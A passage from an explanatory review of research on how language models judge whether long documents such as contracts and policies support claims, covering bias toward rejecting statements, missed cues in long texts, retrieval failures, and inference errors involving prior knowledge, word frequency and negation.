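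Rerunning the question without the phrase would test this explanation. If GPT-5 then answered "yes" for most of the 18 policies, it had been following the question as written. If it raised a new objection, the case that it was nit-picking would be much stronger. Alashwali and Alhuzali used one wording, one model and one run, and they leave other question formats to future work. They advise drafting questions for models with extra care, which the evidence supports. Across the other three questions, GPT-5 was stricter than the researchers nine times and more lenient 13 times.

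### The bias towards "false"

There is better evidence that some older models tended to reject statements whatever the question. In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) took 2,290 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage containing relevant facts, and turned every question into two statements, one for yes and one for no, so that exactly one was true. The model saw one statement at a time and judged whether it was true according to the passage.

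Both statements in a pair require the same knowledge. An unbiased model without that knowledge should therefore reject true statements about as often as it accepts false ones. One question asked whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer was "yes" and the statement that it was "no".

All three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. The researchers then tried having each model rewrite the passage and the question in its own words before judging, in the hope that more familiar wording would help. These are the error rates, leaving out cases where the model gave no clear verdict:

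| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | True rejected after rewriting | False accepted after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% | 59% | 24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% | 45% | 10% |

Song and colleagues report that rewriting helped Mistral and ChatGPT, but the improvement is clear only for ChatGPT. Mistral's false rejections fell from 1,052 to 876, but the number of statements it gave no verdict on rose from 429 to 792, so it was no better on the statements it did judge.

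Rewriting the passage made GPT-4 stricter, raising its false rejections by 19 percentage points and lowering its false acceptances by 8. When asked to extract useful facts from the passage, GPT-4 often returned nothing, or a remark that there was no information related to the question. Any system that summarizes a document before judging a claim could have the same problem, because a cautious summary can leave out the evidence that supports the claim.

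The imbalance was smaller on a second, easier set of questions. Harder questions more often require an inference that the passage doesn't state, so part of the bias may come from a tendency not to make such inferences.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

The same group returned to the problem with newer models. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each question in two formats. In one, the model had to say yes or no. In the other, it chose between two full statements, such as "Quartz would be useful" and "Quartz would not be useful". For each format they calculated

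Δ = accuracy when the right answer is no − accuracy when the right answer is yes,

and they defined the bias as half the difference between the two formats:

bias = ½ (Δ_yes/no − Δ_statements).

Suppose a model gets 90% of the "no" questions and 70% of the "yes" questions right in the yes-or-no format, so Δ is 0.20. If it gets 82% and 78% right when choosing between statements, Δ is 0.04 and the bias score is 0.08. A positive score means the model is more likely to answer "no" than to pick a statement with the same meaning.

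The tests covered GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The bias towards answering "no" was most common on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer, where it appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and the reduction is encouraging for document checking. For three of the four models, printing "(A) Yes (B) No" under the question also usually reduced the bias.

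Given the option to answer "unanswerable" on questions beyond its knowledge, GPT-4o switched to it for 62% of its wrong "no" answers but only 34% of its right "yes" answers. Many of those "no" answers had therefore stood for "not settled". The option also led models to drop correct answers. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions it had earlier shown it could answer.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a similar effect in legal texts, including contracts. Five models answered questions such as whether a clause was valid or void, and then answered them again in yes-or-no form. In English, GPT-4o chose the negative option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the options were worded like "valid" and "void", and 2,145 times when they were "yes" and "no", an increase of 70%. Across the five models, the increase ranged from 31% to 203%. There was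 no clear pattern in German or Polish, and in German GPT-4o chose the negative option less often in yes-or-no form.

After the change, GPT-4o gave 48% more correct "no" answers and 29% more wrong ones, so a larger share of its "no" answers were correct. Gemma 2 27B did badly, giving more than four times as many wrong "no" answers as before.

Braun concludes that models favor the word "no" regardless of its meaning, because "no" was also a common answer to questions like "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The counts don't fit this conclusion very well. GPT-4o chose the positive option 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so to be consistent it should have answered "no, I don't disagree" that many times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also gave that answer less often than consistency required. Either the models tend to reject the statement itself, or they have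 trouble with the double negative.

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged the sentiment of texts more negatively than people did when choosing between two options, but showed no clear bias when rating it on a continuous scale. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the model, with some strongly inclined to say yes and others to say no. Developers therefore can't assume a general bias towards "false" and have to measure it for their particular model and prompt.

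Asking a model to reason step by step before answering increased its bias towards "no" in most of the conditions that Song and colleagues tested in 2025. When models chose between two statements, reasoning consistently improved their scores, but in the yes-or-no format it helped only slightly or lowered their scores. Reasoning may increase the bias because writing out each step gives the model more chances to find a gap between the text and the claim.

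But these were 2024 models prompted to reason. Later models have been trained extensively in reasoning, so the result may not apply to them. GPT-5, one of these later models, was slightly lenient in its answers on the Saudi policies, except on the question about copies. This is weak evidence because the study did not include a version of GPT-5 without reasoning for comparison.

### What might cause it

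A popular explanation is that heavy training against hallucination (inventing facts) teaches models to treat anything a source doesn't state outright as unsupported. This is plausible but largely untested. Song and colleagues suspected in 2024 that training caused the bias, because the bias didn't vary with model size. In 2025 they still listed the link to training as future work.

The prompt is an easier cause to test because anyone can change it. Some prompts tell the model to accept a claim only if the document explicitly states it. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) also allows paraphrases, reasonable summaries and inferences that combine several statements. These prompts define support differently, so a model that follows each one faithfully will give different verdicts on some claims. The Llama 3.3 case suggests that an instruction can address a specific quibble such as rounding. To find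 out how much of a judge's strictness comes from its instructions, researchers would need to run the same claims under both kinds of prompt, use human labels to identify the errors, and compare the results.

The answer format is the best-tested cause. Braun and Song et al. each changed the format without changing the substance of the question, and the verdicts changed.

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) found that leading entailment models struggled when a text implied a claim without stating it. Training language models on a new dataset of such cases made them better at recognizing implied claims, including in other datasets and subjects. So at least some overly literal reading comes from what a model has learned to count as support, and more training can change that.

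### When strictness is right

Apart from legal doctrines that favor literal reading, the main argument for a strict judge is that false acceptances can cost far more than false rejections. Let p be the probability that the document supports the claim, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR, so the judge should accept only when

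p > A / (A + R).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9, and the judge should reject some claims that are probably supported.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) uses a model to judge whether quotations from clinical guidelines support the sentences in a medical answer. If the model can't decide between two verdicts, it is instructed to choose the one that gives the claim less credit, but "only for a true toss-up, not as a general bias". It is also instructed to read the original question and not to penalize a claim for omitting a condition, such as the type of patient, that the question already supplied.

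Requiring a high probability p that the document supports the claim is a sensible way to be strict, because it addresses doubt about the evidence, not differences in wording. If a service's terms restrict accounts to people aged 18 or over, a competent reader has almost no doubt that they support the claim "the service is for adults only", so p is close to 1 and the claim passes even a high threshold.

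A strict judge's rejections are also less reliable when most claims are supported. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 950 are supported. It wrongly rejects 10% of those, or 95 claims, and correctly rejects 45 of the 50 unsupported ones. About two-thirds of the 140 rejected claims are therefore supported. This may be acceptable for drug doses, but in routine contract review, the lawyers may well stop reading the rejections carefully and miss the 45 real problems.

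A judge can avoid some of this trade-off by giving more than two verdicts. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* separates passages that establish the whole claim from those that establish only part of it, and it treats a missing step as unknown, not false. For the 18 Saudi policies that offered a copy but lacked the contested phrase, the judge could report that the policy grants a copy but doesn't mention the format. Customers and regulators could each use the part they needed, without anyone having to decide whether a flat "no" was overcautious.

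When the answer must be yes or no, someone has to choose the threshold for support, even if several judges vote. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that models checking citations disagreed because each had its own threshold, and argues that a majority vote only averages those thresholds without showing which is right. The alternative is to have people label a sample of claims, count the judge's false rejections and false acceptances, and adjust the prompt until the balance suits the use.

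## Cues missed in long documents

However well someone tunes a judge's strictness, its verdict will be unreliable if it leaves the deciding passage out of account. In contracts, policies and reports, that passage is often one of these:

- a definition that changes a word's ordinary meaning, such as "'month' means a period of four weeks"
- an exception, such as "except where clause 14 applies"
- a cross-reference to the clause or document that contains the actual rule
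- a schedule at the back that lists the prices, dates or companies
- a footnote that limits a table to certain years or customers
- an amendment that replaces an earlier clause whose text is still in the file
- a negation far from what it negates, such as "The supplier shall not:" followed by two pages of lettered items

Definitions that appear far from the passages they affect are easy to miss because those passages make sense without them. For example, the clause "either party may terminate on one month's notice" seems complete, and nothing in it indicates that page 40 defines a month as four weeks.

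The passages can also be far apart. For *XL-DocBench* (2026), a set of 1,519 questions about professional documents with a median length of 211 pages, experts marked the pages that each answer depends on. Of the answers, 73% depended on more than one page. These pages spanned a median of only seven pages, but for one question in twenty they spanned 255 or more. *XL-DocBench* aimed for questions that draw on several sections and dropped the easier ones, so ordinary questions are probably less demanding.

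A model can miss a cue because the search step never supplied it, the cue is worded differently from the claim, the model found it but didn't combine it with other passages, or the length of the input made the model less accurate. Researchers have tried to separate these causes, with mixed success.

### Passages that the search leaves out

PolicyLR's search missed the relevant excerpt for almost one true claim in five, and searches do much worse when the answer depends on several passages. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks and searched them for answers to questions that required two to four facts from different articles. The ten best-ranked chunks contained at least one required fact for 82% of the questions, but all the required facts for only 19%.

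A gap that wide needs no special explanation. Suppose the search finds each fact half the time, independently of the others. If half of the questions require two facts and the rest require three, the search will find at least one fact for 81% of the questions and every required fact for 19%.

Given the ten chunks, GPT-5 correctly answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions. It correctly answered 86% when the prompt contained the full text of the articles with the facts, along with 20 irrelevant articles. The second condition was easier because the right articles were certain to be in the prompt, so the difference mostly reflects how hard it is to search a large collection.

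A fairer comparison used the same eleven scientific papers for both methods. The questions identified the relevant paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better with the full papers than with three retrieved paragraphs. With retrieval, they declined to answer 24% to 40% of the questions that the papers answered, compared with 13% to 18% with the full text. In document checking, each of those refusals would be a false rejection. Retrieval did worse partly because a paragraph cut from a paper no longer shows whose paper it is. Restoring the titles and headings raised the scores of four of the five models. With only 38 answerable questions, though, the differences between models mean little.

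### The arithmetic of several cues

Suppose a verdict depends on six passages and the model takes each one into account 95% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that it takes all six into account is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

so about one verdict in four rests on incomplete evidence. To raise the chance to 95%, the model would have to catch each passage about 99.1% of the time.

The assumption that a model misses each cue independently can fail in either direction in real documents. Misses cluster when several cues sit in the same schedule, or when one cue leads to the next. If a model overlooks the clause about "Affiliates", nothing prompts it to look up what an Affiliate is. Retrieval can have the opposite effect because it returns a fixed number of passages, so including one can push out another.

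The estimate that the model has complete evidence for 74% of verdicts is near the low end of the possible range. That range runs from 70%, if no two misses affect the same verdict (6 × 5% = 30% of verdicts have incomplete evidence), to 95%, if all the misses affect the same verdicts. Some verdicts based on incomplete evidence will also be right by luck.

### Wording that doesn't match

The usual test of whether a model can find something in a long text, called a needle-in-a-haystack test, is to plant a sentence in unrelated material and ask about it. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) argued that many such tests are too easy because the question repeats words from the planted sentence. They wrote questions that share as few words as possible with the planted sentence. For example, the text might mention that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which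 character can't eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish.

Small models still do badly on this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on NoLiMa, where its score fell from 30.6% with 4,000 tokens of text to 4.0% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The tests differ in more than vocabulary, so this contrast is only suggestive.

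Banerjee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the planted sentence and changing the question. One version asked about fish-based meals and the other about brandade. They then measured how much text a similarity search had to return to include the planted sentence. The amount stayed fairly small for the question about fish-based meals. For the question about brandade, it grew from about 1,900 characters in a text of 10,000 to more than 202,000 in a text of a million, which is a fifth of the document and defeats the purpose of searching.

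The strongest models tested had little trouble when they read the whole text themselves. On inputs of up to a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash correctly cited the planted sentence 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 did so 95.1% of the time. The rate was 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for the open model GPT-OSS 120B.

These runs included a second planted sentence with the connecting fact. In another version, that sentence contradicted common knowledge, so the model had to rely on the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their accuracy. The open model GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72%, and GPT-OSS 120B fell from 28% to 8%. A weaker model may therefore read "month" in its everyday sense even when a contract in the prompt defines it differently.

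The opposite problem is irrelevant text that looks relevant. Most needle tests use essays as filler, and a sentence about Stuart's diet stands out among essays on start-up companies. A contract clause is harder to pick out, because hundreds of others mention the same parties and use the same defined terms. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) uses a test closer to the contract case. Software generated up to 2,048 simple English sentences about overlapping people and properties, a theorem prover checked which of them contradicted a claim, and the model had to name those lines. For example, "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy" together contradict "Mary is not rich".

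Sileo ran each problem with two kinds of filler, similar generated sentences and sentences from essays. The models did much worse with the similar sentences, and their scores were already dropping sharply at 128 sentences, or roughly 1,600 tokens. When the contradiction depended on two lines among 1,024, no model scored above 20%. The lines they wrongly chose often shared words with the right ones. All the models date from 2024 and had near-perfect scores on the standard needle test at 32,000 tokens. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a model will find the right clause in a contract.

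### Facts found but not combined

To show that a model found the facts but failed to combine them, an experiment has to test separately whether the model found them. Du and colleagues gave models a list of 50 variables and their values, followed by filler and a request to add up three of the values, and separately tested whether the models could recite the list. With about 7,000 tokens in total, Llama 3.1 8B's success at reciting the list fell by 8 points compared with the short version, but its accuracy on the sums fell by 59 points from 96%. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o made no errors on the sums when the filler was blank space.

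Newer models can also combine two facts across much longer texts. Banerjee and colleagues scattered pairs of facts, such as who founded a company and that person's specialty, among thousands of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. But the unrelated facts were easy to tell apart from the planted ones, so these results are close to a best case.

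Novels are a harder test. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the book. They wanted a task that models couldn't solve from memory or plot summaries. They considered the true and false claims about novels in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) vulnerable to these shortcuts. Language models wrote 795 backstories for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books well labeled them. One backstory has the Abbé Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* studying an Indian medical text in Goa. The annotators called this a contradiction partly because he never shows any medical expertise, which a reader can only know from the whole novel. Judging 88% of the backstories required evidence from several parts of the book.

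The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 without the text of the novel, compared with 81.7 for people on a subset. The score is the average of the F1 for each verdict, where F1 combines precision and recall. Without the text, the model relied on what it remembered, and with 40 retrieved passages it scored 60.7. The comparison with people therefore doesn't show how well a model can combine evidence when it has the full book.

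The retrieved passages did change the kind of error models made. GPT-4o's F1 on contradictory backstories rose from 45.8 to 64.6, while its F1 on consistent ones fell from 69.9 to 61.2. Four of the other seven models also improved on contradictions by more than 10 points and got worse on consistent backstories. A few excerpts can apparently expose a conflict, but they can't show that the rest of the book contains none. The standard for judging consistency is also looser than for a contract, because annotators could reject a backstory for clashing with the novel's tone.

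### Length itself

In the blank-space experiments described earlier, length lowered accuracy without any distracting text, but the model still had thousands of tokens to process. Du and colleagues removed this factor by blocking two small open models from attending to the filler at all, which left the distance between the evidence and the question as the only difference from the short version. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama still lost 20 to 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B lost 8 to 34.

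Older models tended to use information at the beginning or end of an input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". To rule out this effect, Du and colleagues put the blank space first, then the evidence, then the question. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

One likely explanation is that models saw fewer examples of words at such late positions during training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* provides some support for this. It describes a way to adjust a model's encoding of word positions to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. The adjustment removed only part of the problem, since the model scored 56.5% with the same method at 4,000 tokens.

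Shortening the input helps as well. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant evidence and then solved the problem in a fresh prompt. Some of that gain was unrelated to length, because the same procedure added 6 points when there was no filler.

All of these results come from mathematics, coding and general question answering, and the largest drops in accuracy are in small models from 2024. They don't justify subtracting 20 points from a current model's accuracy because a contract is long.

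### Errors planted in reports and contracts

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIND, a test built from real documents with a median length of 35,000 tokens. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each document. In one school district's enrollment table, for example, the rows add up to 5,208, but the stated total is 5,155. The models had to list every inconsistency they could find, and they succeeded on a document if the list included the inserted one.

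GPT-5 did best and found 64% of the 375 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61% and GPT-OSS 120B only 6%. Success varied a great deal with the type of document:

| Documents | Average length in tokens | Planted errors GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% |
| Credit analyses of new bonds | 12,000 | 67% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% |
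| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% |

After adjusting for the type of document and the type of error, Lovering and colleagues estimate that each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points for the two best models. Length may not be the cause, since longer documents may also be more complicated. The test also can't show whether models neglect the middle of a document, because most of the planted errors were in the first half.

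FIND requires a wider search than checking a specific claim, because the model has to compare every part of the document with every other part. To check the claim that enrollment was 5,155, it only has to find the relevant table. GPT-5's 36% miss rate is therefore probably higher than the rate at which it misses cues when checking specific claims. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In 45 financial reports with natural errors that analysts had found, mostly in the sums of long tables, the best models found only 7% to 11%.

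*Better Call CLAUSE*, by Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to contracts. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter more than 7,500 contracts in ten ways. The model removed necessary terms, used defined terms inconsistently, broke cross-references, and introduced ambiguities and direct contradictions. Each of these five changes could conflict with either the contract itself or the law, which makes ten.

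Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall above 90% for alterations in the larger group of contracts, but a precision of only about 49%. Its scores on one kind of ambiguity suggest that about half of the contracts were unaltered and that it flagged roughly 95% of those too. A program that always answered "yes" would have been slightly more accurate, so recall can be misleading on its own. The test included only smaller models (the others were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B), so it provides little evidence about the best contract reviewers.

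### Professional documents in 2026

In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells training data, studied questions that professionals had written about real PDFs from their own work. The median document was 27 pages long and the longest was 873. About 71% of the questions required two or more dependent steps, such as using a serial number to choose a wiring diagram and then tracing a wire on it, and 12% required ten or more.

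In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the public leaderboard for a 100-question test from this collection, meeting every grading criterion on 30.7% of the questions. Common failures on the test included ignoring footnotes and exclusions, relying on evidence that a later passage had replaced, and misreading charts and tables. The test keeps only questions that at least two leading models had failed, so the score doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds on everyday documents. Stronger models have come out since July.

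GPT-5.6 Sol met 82.6% of the individual criteria on average. Each question has about 11 criteria, so if successes were independent, the model would have met all of them on only about 12% of questions (0.826¹¹). The actual figure was 30.7%, which suggests that its failures cluster in particular questions. This is encouraging because a model that finds most of the cues in a document is more likely to find the rest than independence would predict.

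Training can reduce these failures. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7, an open model, on 1,465 questions from the collection that were not in the test. The model then met every criterion on 24.5% of test questions, up from 11.0%. On the 19 inputs over 128,000 tokens, the share rose from 10.5% to 30.3%. Nineteen inputs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives no sign that training stops helping as documents get longer.

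Ordinary training data may give models little practice at gathering scattered evidence. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used datasets of questions and answers about long documents. The median answer used five passages, and answers drew on an average of 12.1% of the document. When a document was ten times as long, the answer used only about 40% more evidence. Intermediate reasoning was missing from 43% of the answers.

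When Chen, Jia and colleagues trained models on questions whose answers used more passages and more steps, and kept everything else the same, average scores on six long-document tests rose by 1.16 points. This modest gain is weak evidence that models miss distant exceptions because training has taught them that a few passages are enough.

### Where models do better than people

People miss cues too, as the Saudi study's researchers did with text inside collapsible menus, and it isn't clear that they miss fewer than models do. *Minds versus Machines* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on 1,000 entailment problems. Their overall scores were similar, at 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for people. GPT-4 was clearly better on problems that required several steps or pieces of information, while people were slightly better at simple deductions involving synonyms or negation.

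One proposed reason is that people can hold only about four items in short-term memory, whereas a model can attend to the whole passage at once. Another is that crowd workers earn more by working quickly, so their answers to hard problems may not reflect what a careful person could do. The passages were also no more than a page or so long, so the study is weak evidence about how a lawyer would perform on a 60-page contract.

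FIND provides newer evidence from full-length documents. Lovering and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 scientific papers without planted errors. It reported 196 inconsistencies, and two of the researchers judged 136 of them to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed. None of these changed a paper's conclusions. In the main test, which used financial reports, books and other documents, about half of the additional inconsistencies GPT-5 reported were real. Deciding which were real was difficult, and the financial experts who graded reported inconsistencies agreed on only 59% of them before discussing their answers.

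Half of the 50 papers contained an error that their authors had later found and corrected. GPT-5 caught more than a hundred errors that the authors had missed, but it found only 12 of the 25 they had corrected.

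## Conclusions the text does not license

Invalid inferences often take the form of false acceptances, though some of the same habits also make models reject claims that the document supports.

### Claims the model already believes

Suppose an employee asks whether the staff handbook entitles new parents to paid leave. The handbook explains how to apply for parental leave but never mentions pay. A model trained on text about hundreds of employers who pay for such leave may answer "yes", although the handbook leaves the question open.

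It is hard to show that a model is relying on its training rather than the text, because claims that a text supports are often also true. To separate the two, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, first asked each model whether a claim was true, false or unknown, without giving it any text. They then presented the claim with a one-sentence text in which they had kept the names but replaced the verb phrase with a random one. The original text, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", supports the claim "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered text, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not.

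After the swap, the right verdict was almost always "not supported", whether or not the claim was true. The researchers could then compare how often a model accepted claims it believed with how often it accepted the rest:

ratio = P(accept | random text, claim believed) / P(accept | random text, claim not believed).

A model that judged only by the text would have a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for Google's PaLM. (About 10% of the random texts turned out to support the claim by accident, so a few of these acceptances were correct.)

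The same reliance on memory causes false rejections. In another experiment, the researchers kept the logic of each pair but changed the names, so that a sentence about India exporting rice became one about Helsinki exporting apples. GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of the supported claims with the original names, 55% with other well-known names, and 67% with obscure names. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference. Contracts between private companies are more like the altered sentences than the originals, because the model has no memory of the facts.

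These models are now outdated, and later evidence is mixed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored short arguments separately for whether the conclusion followed and whether it was plausible. Most of the models tested did better when the conclusion both followed and was plausible, or did neither. An argument such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is harder because its conclusion is true but doesn't follow.

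Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, expected a similar effect and found very little. Nine open models turned database facts into sentences. Some facts were true, and others had been altered, for example by moving the Battle of White Mountain from 1620 to 2013. Altered facts lowered the average score for faithfulness to the input by only 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama 4 Scout did write 1620 instead of 2013, but the average for models with more than 100 billion parameters fell only from 4.94 to 4.92. When a second language model was the grader, the overall drop was 0.18. That grader agreed less well with human graders, so relying on it would have made the effect look more than three times as large.

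The two results may differ because restating a fact is easier than judging what follows from it. The 2026 experiment is good evidence that large models can report what a text says even when it conflicts with their training data. It doesn't test whether they would draw the right conclusions from that text.

### Overlapping and common words

The clause "The subcontractors of the Supplier may enter the site" contains every word of the claim "the Supplier may enter the site", in the same order, but does not support it. A model that matches words instead of working out who may enter will accept the claim.

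In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested several shortcuts of this kind. Given a text saying that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers, Google's Gemini Pro accepted the claim that the professor had recommended them. It correctly rejected only 49% of the unsupported claims built this way, and GPT-4 rejected 74%. GPT-4 rejected every unsupported claim that reused the text's words in a different order, such as "The actor encouraged the lawyer" when the lawyer had encouraged the actor. By 2024, then, the strongest model no longer took the crudest form of the shortcut, but it still sometimes took the form that depends on sentence structure. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered its score on that form from 74% to 61%.

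Word frequency is a less obvious shortcut. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often supports a more general one. For example, someone who sprints also runs, and "run" is more common than "sprint". A model can do quite well by accepting claims whose verb is more common than the one in the text. But a model using this shortcut would wrongly accept "the tenant may sell the flat" as supported by "the tenant may sublet the flat", because "sell" is far more common than "sublet".

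McKenna and colleagues found this bias too. They replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so that models couldn't use remembered facts, and again paired each claim with a random text. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept the claim when its verb phrase was more common than the one in the text. Hiding the names weakened the effect of memory but strengthened the effect of word frequency, so it is only a partial remedy.

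Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the comparison with newer open models and then trained them on entailment examples. They split the test pairs by whether the frequency shortcut gave the right answer. The scores below measure how well a model's confidence separated supported claims from unsupported ones:

| Model | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Shortcut right, after training | Shortcut wrong, after training |
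|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Training raised the scores of the three small models by 7 to 18 points on pairs where the shortcut worked and by less than 2 points, if at all, on the others. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the models had become better at inference. The largest model hardly changed, and the study included no frontier models, so the size of the bias in today's best systems is unknown.

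### "Not", "all" and "unless"

A small word such as "not" can reverse which inferences a sentence supports. "The company shares personal data" does not support "the company shares location data", because the company might share only email addresses. But "the company does not share personal data" does support "the company does not share location data", if location data counts as personal. A promise not to share location data doesn't rule out sharing other personal data.

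Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested models of that year on inferences like these. In one item, the text was that Susan made a dress for Jill, and the claim was that she made a *long* dress. The right verdict is "not settled". A March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 88% of such items, while the other models, including a June version of GPT-4, scored 28% to 56%. People were right on about 98% of all the study's items.

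The June version did better than the March version when the right verdict was "supported" and worse when it was "not settled". This looks more like a loss of strictness than a change in reasoning ability. A test of supported claims alone would have shown only the improvement.

Models also make mistakes when the text states something conditionally. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the text "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not support the claim that the student waited. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the unsupported claims of this type, and on 94% when it reasoned step by step. Contracts often use the same sentence pattern, as in "unless the customer objects within ten days, the supplier may subcontract the work".

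The researchers also added an obviously true statement containing a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to the end of ordinary claims. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 86% to 54%. The researchers attribute the drop to the negative word, but some of the new verdicts may be defensible. Under the traditional rule that the text must support the whole claim, a strict judge could answer that the text doesn't establish whether green is red.

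Among these older failures, mishandled negation has the clearest recent evidence. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. They also examined the models' internal workings and found that a model handles "not" mainly by suppressing the original answer, which it still gives if the suppression is too weak. The percentages don't carry over to contracts, because few people ask questions like the one about Spain and answering a question is a different task from judging a claim.

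Some evidence also comes from rules about conduct, where a model that reads "should not" as "should" will reverse the policy's meaning. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation and 100% of the time when it used a compound one.

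### From permission to practice

Assuming that a duty has been fulfilled is a similar mistake to reading "may share" as "shares" in the Schedule B example. A clause that requires the supplier to encrypt backups supports the claim that the supplier must encrypt them, but it isn't evidence that the supplier has done so.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, as when Llama 3 70B took alibaba.com's practice of deleting old data to mean that users have a right to request deletion.

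How often models read permission as practice is an open question. The closest evidence comes from Basmov and colleagues, who tested adverbs that weaken a statement, such as "allegedly", "possibly" and "supposedly". A text reporting that some people were allegedly living in a house doesn't support the claim that they were living there. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right verdict 70% of the time, and every other model did so less than 40% of the time. But "allegedly" is about whether something is true, while "may" in a contract is about whether something is allowed, and all of these models are more than three years old. (Lawyers also dispute what "may" and "shall" mean in particular clauses, which is a separate problem.)

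The easiest precaution is to word the claim so that it matches what that kind of document can establish. "The terms allow the company to share messages with contractors" has a clear verdict, but Schedule B cannot establish what the company actually does.

### Silence read as denial

If a train timetable lists no Sunday service, readers can conclude that no train runs on Sunday. Logicians call this the closed-world convention, under which anything the source leaves out is taken to be false. General law applies to matters a contract leaves out, so the same convention doesn't work for contracts. *Not What You Meant* (2026) notes that reasoning benchmarks usually adopt the closed-world convention without stating it, although the same facts can support different conclusions under another convention.

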